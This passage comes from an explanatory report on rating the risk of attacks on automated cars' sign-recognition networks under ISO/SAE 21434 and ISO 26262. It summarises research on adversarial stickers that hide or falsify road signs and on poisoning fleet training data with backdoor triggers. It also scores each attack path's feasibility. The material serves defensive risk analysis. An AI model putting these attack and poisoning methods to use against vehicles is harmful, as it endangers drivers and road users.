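| YOLO v5, 30 mph | 41% → 62% | 0% → 80% |
| YOLO v5, 35 mph | 41% → 62% | 0% → 100% |

An attack's success rate against the model is therefore a poor predictor of its success rate against the vehicle. The original attack fooled YOLO v2 more often than the redesigned attack fooled YOLO v5, but only the redesigned attack made the car run the sign.

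The 0% results for the original attacks also depend on the car. In a further test at 35 mph, Wang and colleagues varied the tracker and the braking. One original attack still failed whenever the car could brake at 6 metres per second squared, but with braking at 3.4 metres per second squared, the car crossed the line in 20% to 50% of runs.

The researchers also tested a printed T-shirt from earlier work that hides a pedestrian from the detector. Before any redesign, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs, so the result also doesn't extend to every object.

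### What happened with recent production cars?

The largest test on recent cars is in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four production cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They list five possible models, including the Tesla Model 3 and Toyota Camry, but don't reveal which four they used.

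The researchers put attack stickers on stop signs and 25 mph (40 km/h) speed-limit signs, then drove past them at 5 mph (8 km/h) on the roof of a car park. They used three published methods to make stickers designed to hide the sign, and prepared them on public models without knowing what software the cars used. An attack counted as successful if the dashboard failed to display the sign when it should have.

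Only two of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack worked. In both, the attack hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs. None of the 18 combinations with a speed-limit sign worked on the three cars that could read one. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average of about 52% when transferring them to other models.

#### Cars that remember signs

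Wang and colleagues think a form of memory they found in the cars is part of the explanation. They displayed a sign in front of each car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. A tracker normally drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location.

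This makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to add a false one. Suppose a car has *m* separate chances to recognise a sign as it approaches, and the attack succeeds at each one with probability *x*. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed every time, while a false sign has to fool the car only once:

- probability of hiding the sign = *x*^*m*
- probability of adding a false sign = 1 − (1 − *x*)^*m*

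With *x* = 50% and *m* = 5, the attacker has a 3% chance of hiding the sign and a 97% chance of adding a false one. The calculation treats the chances as independent, but a sticker that fails at 30 metres may well fail again at 25 metres, so the gap between the two percentages is probably smaller in practice.

When the researchers applied a version of this formula to results measured on research models, the success rate of one sign-hiding attack fell from 57% to 7%. They also transferred two attacks from the same earlier paper to six other models, and estimated a success rate of 12% for hiding a sign and 64% for adding one.

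Sign memory can't explain all the car park results, so differences between the cars' recognition models must matter too. The car that didn't remember signs resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the only car that the stickers fooled had sign memory.

The low speed probably also helped the cars recognise the sign. The runs began about 50 metres away, which takes 22 seconds to cover at 5 mph but 1.5 seconds at 120 km/h. A car on a motorway has fewer chances to recognise a sign of the same size, so hiding it could be easier there, although motorway signs are usually larger. The researchers watched the display, not the car's speed, so the study doesn't show what speed control would have done.

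### The 2026 taxonomy

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues looked for attacks that affected the whole vehicle. They started with 9,748 papers and ended with 21, of which 18 are about cars and three about drones. Most of the attacks ran in simulators, and a few involved a real vehicle such as a Tesla.

Most of the papers are about evasion, and perception is the most common target. Wrong steering predictions usually made the vehicle leave its path, while missed or falsely detected objects led to crashes or sudden changes in speed. Most attackers needed full knowledge of the neural network but very little knowledge of the rest of the vehicle. Only four papers describe attacks that worked without knowledge of the network.

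The taxonomy includes only papers that reported a failure of the whole system, so an analyst can't use its 21 successful attacks to estimate how often attacks affect the vehicle. An analyst can still use it to learn what can happen after a model makes a mistake. The taxonomy appeared in June 2026, but its database search ended in January 2024, so it largely misses newer work.

### Tests on whole driving systems

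Newer driving systems often combine the views from several cameras into one overhead view of the scene. *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu, 2025) reports attacks on four research models of this kind, using data from the CARLA driving simulator. Attacks often transferred from one model to another, and adding lidar gave only limited protection. The researchers also connected perception to a planner and illustrated a case in which the system failed to detect a car and a collision followed, though one case doesn't show how often this would happen.

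In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) tested attacks on small robot cars moving at 1 to 2 metres per second. They ran each attack ten times, and each run had five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack. False lane lines from a projector changed the steering by an average of 0.27 on the robot's own scale, compared with 0.72 when the attacker overwrote the steering output.

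The projector attack is the most relevant to the example car because it needs no access to the vehicle. But the robots had one camera, no sensor fusion and a simple controller that turned the network's output into steering, so there was little to stop a wrong output from changing how they drove. A full-size car with more checks could react less to the attack, or it could do more damage at motorway speed.

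#### End-to-end and vision-language models

An end-to-end model is a single network that turns sensor data into driving commands. It has no separate tracker or planner to catch a mistake, so its errors go directly into those commands. The taxonomy covers 21 papers and classifies the systems attacked in seven of them as end-to-end. In one of the seven, an altered billboard made the vehicle steer off the road, and in another, painted lines made it turn the wrong way.

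Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which process both images and text. *METADV* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) presents a platform for testing these models along with older kinds. The platform supports four end-to-end models, three models based on language models, and five commercial vehicles, including two Teslas and a Xiaomi SU7. It can also record how often a human driver takes over, which would help with Level 3 systems. The paper reports no attack results, so an analyst can't use it as evidence that these models are safe or vulnerable.

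### Has anyone attacked a car this way on purpose?

All the attacks above were research tests, and in January 2026 the NIS Cooperation Group knew of no recorded attack on a vehicle's onboard AI.

The group's warning that an attack would be hard to prove also applies to threat A. After a crash, investigators could find that the car had been speeding and that a sign had tape on it, but they would need the car's recorded data to connect the two. People also put stickers on road signs for reasons unrelated to automated cars.

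### Evidence for threat A

In threat A's attack path, the evidence that the car misreads the sign is stronger than the evidence that it then speeds up. Production cars have misread altered speed-limit signs, and in McAfee's test the car also sped up. For recent cars, the best evidence is the car park tests, in which every attack on a speed-limit sign failed. But those attacks tried to stop the car from detecting the sign, while threat A changes 80 to 120.

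A sticker that makes a speed limit of 80 read as 120 combines hiding a sign with adding one. The car has to miss the 80, but a single reading of 120 might be enough. If the car keeps its first reading, the sticker has to work from far away, where it covers only a few pixels. It only has to work at close range if a later reading replaces the first. An analyst would need to ask the developers which rule the car follows.

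The analyst should also consider attacks that only hide a sign. If a car driving at 120 misses an 80 sign, it will continue at 120, which leads to the same damage scenario. Hiding a sign requires less of the attacker than making the model read a specific wrong number, although memory makes hiding harder to achieve.

The driver is a weaker safeguard in the example car than in the McAfee test, because they would probably have to notice the speed without a warning.

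Much of this evidence comes from one research group. Sato, Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen all co-wrote the Dirty Road paper, the 2022 review and both studies led by Wang. Their results are consistent with each other, but independent tests would make them more convincing. For its own TARA, a carmaker would learn most by driving the complete car past altered signs on a closed track at motorway speed, with the map check and speed control switched on.

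### Evidence for threat B

There is less evidence for threat B, the poisoned fleet data. Researchers have shown that poisoned models can respond to hidden triggers, including in lane detection, but the vehicle-level evidence is thin. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues list three papers in which an attacker interferes with training or with the trained model:

- In one, a poisoned research model steered a vehicle off the road when it saw a trigger on a billboard.
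- In another, the target was a learned controller for congested traffic. The trigger was a combination of speed and position, and the controller caused collisions.
- In the third, the researchers changed the weights of a driving agent in the CARLA simulator directly, which belongs in a separate threat scenario.

The billboard test is the closest to threat B because in both, a visible object triggers hidden behaviour that changes how the vehicle drives. But its target was a steering model, not a sign reader, and none of the three attacks passed through a fleet's labelling process. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues consider attacks during training difficult because the attacker must break in or have an accomplice inside the company. The "BO" signs in threat B require neither, but it is uncertain whether enough pictures of them would get through labelling and testing to change the next version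 of the network.

Tracking might offer less protection against a poisoned network than against a sticker, because a sticker often works only at some distances, while a poisoned network could make the same mistake in every frame where the trigger is visible. It could still help if the car remembers signs. In step B7, the attacker needs the network to ignore an 80 sign with tape on it. The tape may be too small to see from far away, and if the network reads 80 at that point, the car would slow down even if the network ignores the sign up close.

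## How is the feasibility of such an attack rated?

The analyst rates the feasibility of each attack path separately from the attack's success rate, because an attack that works every time can still be hard to carry out. ISO/SAE 21434 contains three example approaches but doesn't prescribe any of them.

### The three approaches

Breier and Hou compare the approaches, which use very different amounts of information:

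- **Attack vector:** the analyst considers only how the attacker reaches the target. Access over a network gives a high rating, access from an adjacent network medium, local access low and physical access very low.
- **CVSS:** the Common Vulnerability Scoring System is a general method for scoring software weaknesses. The analyst combines the attack vector with the attack's complexity, the privileges the attacker needs and whether a user has to do something.
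- **Attack potential:** the analyst adds up points for the effort the attacker needs. More points mean a harder attack and therefore a lower feasibility.

Attack potential lets the analyst describe threats A and B in the most detail. The standard's example values are below, and Unger and colleagues reproduce them.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day: 0; up to 1 week: 1; up to 1 month: 4; up to 6 months: 17; longer: 19 |
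| Specialist expertise | Layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public: 0; restricted: 3; confidential: 7; strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0; specialised: 4; bespoke: 7; multiple bespoke: 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 points gives high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and applying it. The window of opportunity depends on how easily and for how long the attacker can get the necessary access.

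Most attack paths have several steps, so the analyst also needs a rule for combining them. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) assigns the whole path the highest level of expertise that any step needs. Its example path takes an expert 14 days with standard equipment, public information and unlimited access. In the table above, the time scores 4 points, the expertise 6 and the other factors 0, for a total of 10, which agrees with the paper's high feasibility rating.

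### Scoring threat A

In threat A, the attacker practises on a rented car and then puts a sticker on a motorway sign. The scores below are illustrative and don't come from a real TARA. They cover three attackers: one who finds a working sticker by trial and error, one who needs the network's weights to design it, and one who copies a sticker someone else designed.

| Factor | Trial and error | Needs the weights | Copies a sticker |
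|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 18 | 1 |
| Feasibility | High | Medium | High |

The trial-and-error attacker is scored as someone who knows how to design adversarial patterns and needs a few weeks. The car's display shows whether a sticker works, so the attacker needs no confidential information. A rented car and a printer count as standard equipment. The window of opportunity is rated easy because nobody guards the sign, although the attacker still has to reach it unnoticed.

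The rating depends heavily on some of these judgements. If finding the sticker takes five weeks instead of four, the time score rises from 4 to 17 and the total from 11 to 24, so the rating drops from high to low. If it takes four weeks but the analyst rates the window of opportunity for a sign beside a busy motorway as moderate, the total is 14 and the rating is medium. Breier and Hou cite Greiner and colleagues, who found that analysts understand "window of opportunity" in very different ways.

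#### Does the attacker need the weights?

Changing only this assumption adds 7 points if the weights are confidential and 11 if they are strictly confidential. The total rises from 11 to 18 or 22, and the rating falls to medium or low.

*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) shows a similar effect with two simulated attackers who send false position data to a lane-keeping system. The attacker who needs confidential design data scores 21 (low feasibility), while the one who needs only recorded vehicle data scores 8 (high feasibility). The paper attributes the 13-point difference to removing the need for design data, but the knowledge factor accounts for only 7 points. Elapsed time and expertise account for 3 points each. An analyst who changes the assumption about the weights should therefore check the other factors too.

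Published attacks often assume more access than a real attacker would have. Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024), in *Crash Course*, reviewed 14 evasion attacks and identified four common requirements:

- access to the model's parameters, which they consider unrealistic in many cases
- access to its output, for which the attacker would need the target vehicle's recognition model
- direct control of its input, for which the attacker would have to get into the vehicle's internal network
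- a physical object in the right place, for which the attacker has to know the target's route and allow for conditions such as weather

Attackers may still be able to get parameters that are hard to obtain. Breier and Hou rate knowledge as public unless there is evidence that the attacker needs controlled information and can't recover it from a spare unit. Under this rule, an attacker who extracts the weights from a spare control unit gets 0 points for knowledge, but the extraction takes time and equipment. If the whole attack takes an expert up to six months with specialised equipment, the total is 17 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 28, which makes the feasibility very low.

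The easiest attack path determines the feasibility of the threat scenario, so access to the model's weights matters only if trial and error fails. McAfee's tape test needed no such access, but the car park tests on newer cars suggest that stickers designed without it may fail. A carmaker can find out which result applies to its own car by testing the car against such stickers.

### Scoring threat B

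Threat B has several attack paths with different scores. The table compares an attacker who puts up "BO" signs for the fleet to photograph with one who bribes a worker at the labelling contractor.

| Factor | "BO" signs | Bribed labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4: making and placing signs | 4: finding and bribing the worker |
| Expertise | 6: predicting how training will go | 3: choosing which labels to change |
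| Knowledge | 7: how the carmaker selects and checks images | 3: labelling instructions shared with the contractor |
| Window of opportunity | 4: cars have to pass and report the signs | 4: the worker sees only some of the images |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 14 |
| Feasibility | Low | Medium |

Bribing the labeller is the easier path, so threat scenario B gets a medium rating. But these scores leave out the attacker's wait for the carmaker to train and release the next version. If the wait is longer than six months and the analyst counts it, the time score becomes 19. The totals then rise to 36 and 29, and both paths are rated very low.

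It isn't obvious whether waiting should count, because the standard's time factor includes applying the attack, which could mean everything up to the moment the car fails to slow down. Leaving out the wait seems more sensible, as long as the analyst records the choice, because waiting takes the attacker almost no effort and a patient attacker is nearly as dangerous as a hurried one. The long delay still gives the carmaker time to find the poisoned data.

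There is also little evidence for the other scores. In *RMF*, Schröder and Breier (2024) measured the effort of poisoning a network that classifies German road signs. Altering half of the training data reduced the network's accuracy from 94% to 6%. They counted 21 steps in the attack, which took 1,037 seconds (about 17 minutes) on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card.

This suggests that computing power isn't much of an obstacle. But the 17 minutes covers only the computation, and the attacker in the experiment already had the training data. A carmaker would also notice if half its images were poisoned, or if the next version could no longer read ordinary signs. In threat B, the attacker has to change how the model responds to a few signs while it still reads the others correctly. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* describes such an attacker as altering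 a limited number of samples, so that the dataset still passes validation. Nobody has measured how many altered samples would be needed for the "BO" signs.

Schröder and Breier also conclude that they can't express the attacker's effort as a single value, because seconds, steps and computing resources have no common unit. The standard's points provide a common unit, but they rely on a judgement that six months of work counts about as much as 17 points from any other factor.

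Marchiori and colleagues leave poisoning out of their review because they expect carmakers to produce their own datasets and check them by hand. That expectation is too optimistic for threat B, because the "BO" images come from the carmaker's own fleet and have correct labels.

### What counts as physical access?

Breier and Hou show that two of the three approaches give every attack that requires physical access a very low rating. With the attack-vector approach, this is simply the definition. With CVSS, it follows from the formula for the exploitability score *E*:

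*E* = 8.22 × *V* × *C* × *P* × *U*

The four variables stand for attack vector (*V*), complexity, privileges and user interaction. Physical access gives *V* a value of 0.20, and the other three multiply to 0.556 at most. The highest possible score for a physical attack is therefore 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.556 = 0.91, which falls within the very low band of scores up to 1.05. Extracting a key for the whole fleet through an open debugging port gets the same rating as extracting one from a thoroughly tested security chip.

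With the standard's example matrix, an attack with very low feasibility gets a risk value of at most 2, even if its impact is rated worst. Breier and Hou say that organisations commonly act on risks of 3 or higher, so such organisations would do nothing about any of these attacks.

#### Does this apply to a road sign?

Breier and Hou studied attacks on the hardware of genuine control units, such as measuring a chip's power consumption or disturbing it with an electromagnetic pulse. They caution that feasibility has to be interpreted separately for sensor spoofing and supply-chain manipulation. Their arithmetic still applies to threat A if the analyst classifies it as physical, but that classification is doubtful.

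In CVSS, an attack is physical if the attacker touches the vulnerable component. The attacker in threat A touches a sign, but the vulnerable component is in a passing vehicle. MITRE ATLAS uses the word more broadly, and its "physical environment access" means access to wherever the model's data is collected. An analyst who takes the word "physical" from ATLAS and looks it up in the standard's attack-vector table, which uses it in a different sense, will rate the feasibility of the sticker attack very low.

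The closest alternative is to classify the attack as adjacent, since the attacker has to get near the car's route. This would raise the attack-vector rating from very low to medium. For a complex attack that needs no privileges or help from the user, the CVSS score would rise from 0.52 to 1.62 (8.22 × 0.62 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85), which is above the very low range. But the adjacent category is meant for attackers on a nearby network, so it doesn't fit well either.

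Threat B is just as hard to classify. The "BO" signs look like a physical attack, while breaking into the image server over the internet is a network attack with a high rating. Neither label reflects how hard it is to get a poisoned example through labelling and training. Attack potential is the better choice for both threats, and Breier and Hou recommend it for hardware attacks when resistance to them needs evidence.

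### Designing an attack once and using it many times

Attack potential has problems of its own. Designing a sticker may take an expert weeks, but anyone can print a copy. Breier and Hou found the same problem with hardware attacks. They scored an electromagnetic attack on a control unit's start-up or update check for different attackers:

| Attacker | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| First attacker, with their own unit | 27 | Very low |
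| Follower, with their own unit | 11 | High |
| Follower in a workshop | 15 | Medium |
| Follower with brief, unauthorised access | 21 | Low |

A follower repeats a published attack. The hardware is the same in every row, yet the attack receives all four possible ratings.

Smart card evaluators score the effort of discovering an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't make this distinction, so Breier and Hou suggest rating the effort of repeating the attack, unless evidence shows that the attacker has to redo the development work for each unit.

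This rule suits threat A, because cars with the same software version run the same network. Even if the first attacker needs the weights and scores 18, someone who copies the finished sticker scores 1. The rating would change from medium to high as soon as the design became public. A new version of the network might make the sticker useless, so the score of 1 applies only to versions shown to be vulnerable.

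In threat B, a follower could skip the poisoning. Once the fleet has installed the poisoned version, anyone who knows the trigger can carry out the attack by putting tape on a sign. That also scores about 1 point, so the carmaker should rate the threat again if it discovers that cars are already running such a version.

#### Attacks on a whole fleet

The five factors also leave out how many cars an attack affects. Poisoning one car's network gets the same score as poisoning 100,000 networks through the same update, although the second attack gains the attacker far more for the effort.

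Breier and Hou account for an attack's leverage separately from its feasibility score. They call the leverage extended if the attack's result works on other units or defeats a check that other protections depend on. The carmaker then needs stronger evidence before claiming that the attack is difficult. If the impact is also major or severe, the carmaker has to provide test results, not just a written argument or a supplier's summary. Until it has those results, it gets no credit for resistance to the attack.

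These rules were designed for hardware, but their reasoning also applies well to learned perception. Every car runs the same weights, so both threats have extended leverage. Under the rules, an analyst couldn't add 7 points for the attacker needing the weights until testers had tried stickers designed without them on the actual car. The car park tests provide the right kind of evidence, but only for attacks that hide signs.

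The hardware scores themselves don't apply to attacks on road signs, because they depend on unrelated equipment and published attacks. Breier and Hou also haven't tested whether different analysts would reach the same ratings with their method. They applied it to a representative design, not to a carmaker's real TARA. Because the ten published attacks they checked it against were all successful, they can't tell how often the method would lead to unnecessary tests.

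### Can ATLAS maturity labels support a rating?

MITRE ATLAS is of limited help in rating feasibility because its maturity labels grade the evidence for a technique, not the effort it takes. Cunningham and Dotter say that the maturity filter on the ATLAS website helps users prioritise between emerging and mature threats, which makes it useful for deciding which entries to read first.

The labels can't replace a score because attacks with the same label can differ in feasibility. Among the entries for threat A, white-box optimisation has the same label as the two black-box methods, although it requires the model's weights, a requirement that could add 7 to 11 points. Evade AI Model and Training Data Poisoning also share a label, but in the examples above threat A scores high and threat B medium.

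A label can help the analyst rate elapsed time and expertise, because both depend on what attackers already know. If a technique is Demonstrated or Realized, somebody has made it work and may have published the procedure. The analyst can read the case study and decide whether follower scores are justified. Breier and Hou count a known attack only if it targeted the same component family or security mechanism in a comparable configuration. An attack on face recognition wouldn't count for a sign-reading network.

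A Feasible label doesn't show that an attack is difficult either. The attack may be easy, but nobody has had a reason to use it or has reported doing so. When a label changes from Feasible to Demonstrated, the analyst could recheck the old rating, just as Breier and Hou reopen a decision when someone publishes an attack on a similar component.

### Published ratings of attacks on automated vehicles

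Two reviews from 2024 rate attacks on automated vehicles without using the standard's points. *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024) rates them by "daily-life risk", the likelihood that someone will use an attack in real life. It reviews 56 papers from 2017 to 2023 and sorts the attacks into eight types.

Only three of the seven identified measures are scored: how easily an attacker can deploy the attack, how hard it is to notice, and how much it costs. Each gets a value of 1, 2/3 or 1/3, with higher values for attacks that are easier, stealthier or cheaper. The risk score is the product of the three values.

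| Attack type | Ease of deployment | Stealth | Low cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Printed patch | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Camouflage covering an object | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 3D object | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.07 |
| Light projection, laser or sound (each) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |

The sticker in threat A is a printed patch, while a convincing fake sign is closer to a printed image. Both rank near the top, consistent with the high feasibility in the example scores. Laser attacks rank low partly because one published setup costs around $10,000, is hard to carry and is easy to see.

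Chakraborty and Chen call their values subjective and say that finding the real ones would require a user study. The score also works better as a ranking than as a likelihood. As a likelihood, a score of 1 would mean that an attacker is certain to use a printed image, and the lack of recorded attacks doesn't support that.

A bigger problem is that the score leaves out whether the attack works. Chakraborty and Chen left four measures for later, including effectiveness and robustness. Most attacks have since failed in the car park tests, which shows how much this omission matters. If printed patches received 1/3 for effectiveness, their score would fall from 0.67 to 0.22. They would then rank below 3D objects, provided that 3D objects received the full value for effectiveness.

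The other review, *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles* (Grosse and Alahi, 2024), covers more than 170 papers and a wider range of attacks, including backdoors, privacy breaches and model copying. It rates exposure and severity qualitatively instead of giving a numerical score. Exposure here describes an attack, not a driving situation, so an analyst can't use it as the exposure rating in a HARA.

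Grosse and Alahi found that the field needed more realistic security tests and a better balance between the sensors, attackers and types of attack that researchers study. They also wanted more work on attacks during training, on whether attacks transfer between models, on whole driving systems and on defences.

In later work, attacks often transferred between the research models that Xie and colleagues tested, but rarely to the production cars in the car park tests. An analyst therefore shouldn't lower the expertise or knowledge score for threat A just because an attack transferred between two research models.

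Attacks during training are less well studied in whole vehicles, so several of the scores for threat B are guesses. A carmaker could replace some of them with measurements by adding known numbers of "BO" images to a copy of its training data and checking how many it takes for the next version to start ignoring taped signs.

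## How is a threat scenario tied to an ISO 26262 hazard?

A risk value combines feasibility with impact, and the safety part of the impact has to come from ISO 26262. The damage scenario links the threat scenario to the hazard. A damage scenario that involves injury should correspond to a hazardous event in the HARA, because both describe what the car does and the driving situation in which somebody could get hurt.

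The threat scenario has no counterpart in the HARA. It describes a cause, such as altering a sign or bribing a labeller, while the safety team looks for other causes of the same behaviour, such as a memory fault. An analyst therefore can't match an ATLAS technique directly to a hazard, and has to write the damage scenario first and then find the hazardous event that fits it.

### Severity classes and impact ratings

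According to LDRA, a vendor of software-testing tools, ISO/SAE 21434 takes its safety impact ratings from the definitions of the HARA's four severity classes. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists these definitions, which appear below with the matching impact ratings.

| Severity class | Injuries | Safety impact rating |
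|---|---|---|
| S0 | None | Negligible |
| S1 | Light and moderate | Moderate |
| S2 | Severe and life-threatening, survival probable | Major |
| S3 | Life-threatening, survival uncertain | Severe |

The names can be confusing, because the definition of S2 includes severe injuries but only S3 counts as a severe impact.

The rating also depends on how the analyst words the damage scenario. In the standard's headlamp example, which Marques and colleagues reproduce, the collision with a tree at medium speed is in class S3, so the impact is severe. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* rates the "unexpected loss of head light" as only major. That wording omits the speed and the tree, which may explain the lower rating. Analysts can avoid such differences by copying the driving situation from the hazardous event into the damage scenario.

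A damage scenario that involves no injury does not have to be linked to a hazardous event. In another part of the headlamp example, an attack leaves the lights stuck on low beam, which has a moderate operational impact. The risk values for the two headlamp scenarios are S:4 (safety) and O:2 (operational), so only the 4 concerns safety. Theft of the example car's model weights would be a financial loss and would have no entry in the HARA.

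### Why the ASIL doesn't measure the risk of attack

Severity is the only HARA rating in this mapping. The ASIL combines three ratings, but it is unsuitable here because it includes no estimate of how likely a fault is, let alone an attack. LDRA compares calculating a risk value with calculating an ASIL because both account for severity and likelihood, but the comparison works for severity and not for the likelihood of a fault or attack.

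In the table that Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce, the ASIL depends on the sum of the three class numbers. For example, S3, E4 and C3 add up to 10.

| Sum of severity, exposure and controllability | Level |
|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | QM |

#### Exposure

An event with S3 and C3 gets ASIL D if the driving situation is common (E4) but only ASIL A if it is very rare (E1). The lower rating makes sense for random faults, which seldom coincide with a rare situation, but an attacker can choose the situation. For example, they could put the sticker on the last sign before some roadworks on the evening when the queue is longest.

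Abbaspour and colleagues assessed a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. They rated its unintended activation S2 and C2 and labelled it QM, which under the table requires an exposure of E1 or E2. They attribute the QM label to the driver's continuing responsibility for the car. If an attacker could switch the feature on deliberately, the analyst would still start from S2, which gives a major impact. With high feasibility, the risk value would be 4 out of 5, even though the function has no ASIL.

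#### Controllability

Controllability is also a poor measure of how likely an attack is, but it affects how much harm follows. The engineering company in-tech (2016) considers controllability usually low in security, because few drivers would recognise an attack or respond quickly enough. That is too general for threat A, the altered speed-limit sign, because the driver only has to notice that the car is going too fast, not that it is under attack. In the example car, however, the person in the driver's seat may not be looking.

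An attacker may also be able to make the car harder to control, for instance by silencing a warning, as in the Camry tests.

#### Independent failures

Safety engineers often rely on two redundant parts not failing together. If each part fails on one trip in 10,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on one trip in 100 million. An attacker who disables one part raises the chance of losing both to one in 10,000, and an attacker who can disable both doesn't have to wait for a random failure.

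One part of ISO 26262, ISO (2018), covers decomposition, in which developers divide a safety requirement between separate elements, and the analysis of dependent failures, which checks whether elements are independent. However, a check for shared causes such as a common power supply won't necessarily reveal what an attacker could do. For example, a carmaker might install two sign-reading networks on separate computers and compare their outputs. The comparison would catch a fault in one computer. But if developers trained both networks on the same fleet images, threat B (the poisoned training data) could affect both, and they might give the same wrong answer.

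Redundant chips have a similar weakness. A lockstep microcontroller runs the same calculation on two processor cores and compares the results. Breier and Hou cite research showing that even such chips certified for ASIL D are susceptible to fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip to change its behavior. Equipment for disturbing the voltage starts at tens of dollars. A high ASIL is therefore no evidence that a part can resist an attack.

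Fraunhofer IEM, a German research institute, has proposed a method for testing such assumptions. The method finds the critical combinations of attacks and faults that lead to a hazard, then tests whether fewer events are enough to cause it. If they are, a safety or security mechanism isn't working as intended.

### From known hazards to attacks

A carmaker usually has a HARA before it starts the TARA, so the security team can begin with the hazards and look for attacks that could cause them. *Safety goals in vehicle security analyses* (Förster, Loderhose et al., 2019) describes a method for this, which a later paper attributes to Bosch engineers. The method adds the safety goals from the HARA to the security goals in the TARA, then uses attack potential to rate how easily an attacker could violate each goal. The paper applies it to an automated emergency braking system.

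Their risk measure uses the severity and controllability ratings from the HARA. Including controllability has an advantage over using severity alone, which would give threat A the same impact rating in a Level 2 car, whose driver should be watching the road, as in the Level 3 example car.

The later paper is Dantas, Barner and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Vehicle SOA Threat Analysis Using a Model-Based Methodology*. They applied the same idea to Baidu's Apollo system and traced each hazard to possible attacks in several steps:

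1. **Hazard:** the car keeps the wrong distance from other objects. They rated this S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D.
2. **Loss scenario:** this is a way in which the hazard can come about. In one, the planning software sends a wrong trajectory to the control software.
3. **Assets:** these are the planning and control software, the message with the trajectory, and the hardware that runs the software.
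4. **Security property:** a wrong message points to integrity, and a missing message points to availability.
5. **Threat scenario:** STRIDE suggests how someone could violate the property, for example by spoofing the message.
6. **Attack paths:** a program searches a model of the vehicle for routes an attacker could take.

The damage scenario comes directly from the hazard, so it is linked to the HARA from the start. The team can also check that it has considered every known cause of a hazard. Starting from 4 hazards and 21 loss scenarios, Dantas and colleagues found 246 attack paths.

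The same steps would work for threat A. The hazard is excessive speed, the loss scenario is a wrong speed limit from the network, and the security property lost is integrity. Dantas and colleagues treat sensors as public interfaces that outsiders can exploit, so an attack through the camera fits their model.

Threat B is harder to find this way because the assets in step 3 are all in the car. The analyst would get as far as the network's software and perhaps the update that delivered it. To find the poisoned images, they would also have to ask how a genuine update could contain a bad network.

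Dantas and colleagues also point out that confidentiality can't come from a safety analysis, because losing it doesn't cause safety-related damage. This is true of the immediate effect, but stolen weights can help an attacker target the sign later, so the theft should still appear as a step in an attack path.

### From threats to missing hazards

A security team that considers only hazards already in the HARA can't find one that the safety team missed. Other methods start with threats. Czekster's timeline of risk methods lists SAHARA (2015), which combines HARA with the STRIDE threat categories, and TARA+ (2019), which is for automated driving. TARA+ covers attacks from outside the vehicle, including changes to infrastructure, so it is useful for threats involving road signs.

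Suppose the safety team has considered only errors that make the speed limit too high. The security analyst notices that a sticker could make the car read an 80 sign as 30 and brake sharply with traffic close behind. The analyst reports this to the safety team, which looks for a fault with the same effect. A memory error could also change the stored limit to 30, so the event belongs in the HARA.

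The safety team might rate the event S2 because survival is probable, E4 because following traffic is common, and C2 because the drivers behind can normally brake in time. These ratings sum to 8, which gives ASIL B. In the TARA, S2 gives a major impact. If the sticker is as easy to make as the one in threat A, the risk value is 4.

A new event belongs in the HARA only if a fault could make the car behave the same way, because ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and excludes what ISO calls "nominal performance". Otherwise, the damage scenario stays in the TARA, though the safety team can still help estimate the injuries. Dirt on a sign could cause sharp braking without a fault or an attacker, and that case belongs under ISO 21448.

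Working in both directions takes more time, but each direction covers a weakness of the other. Another option is to use a single process for safety and security from the beginning, as Sharma, Flores and colleagues (2019) did to look for gaps in existing automotive designs.

### What do the standards require the teams to share?

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 added references to cybersecurity. Its objectives include a safety culture that promotes effective communication with other disciplines related to functional safety. The training company Tonex describes a more specific requirement for organisations to create and maintain "effective communication channels" between functional safety, cybersecurity and other relevant disciplines.

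ISO 26262 also has an annex on how functional safety and cybersecurity might interact. It is about two pages long and only informative, so a carmaker can comply with the standard without following the annex.

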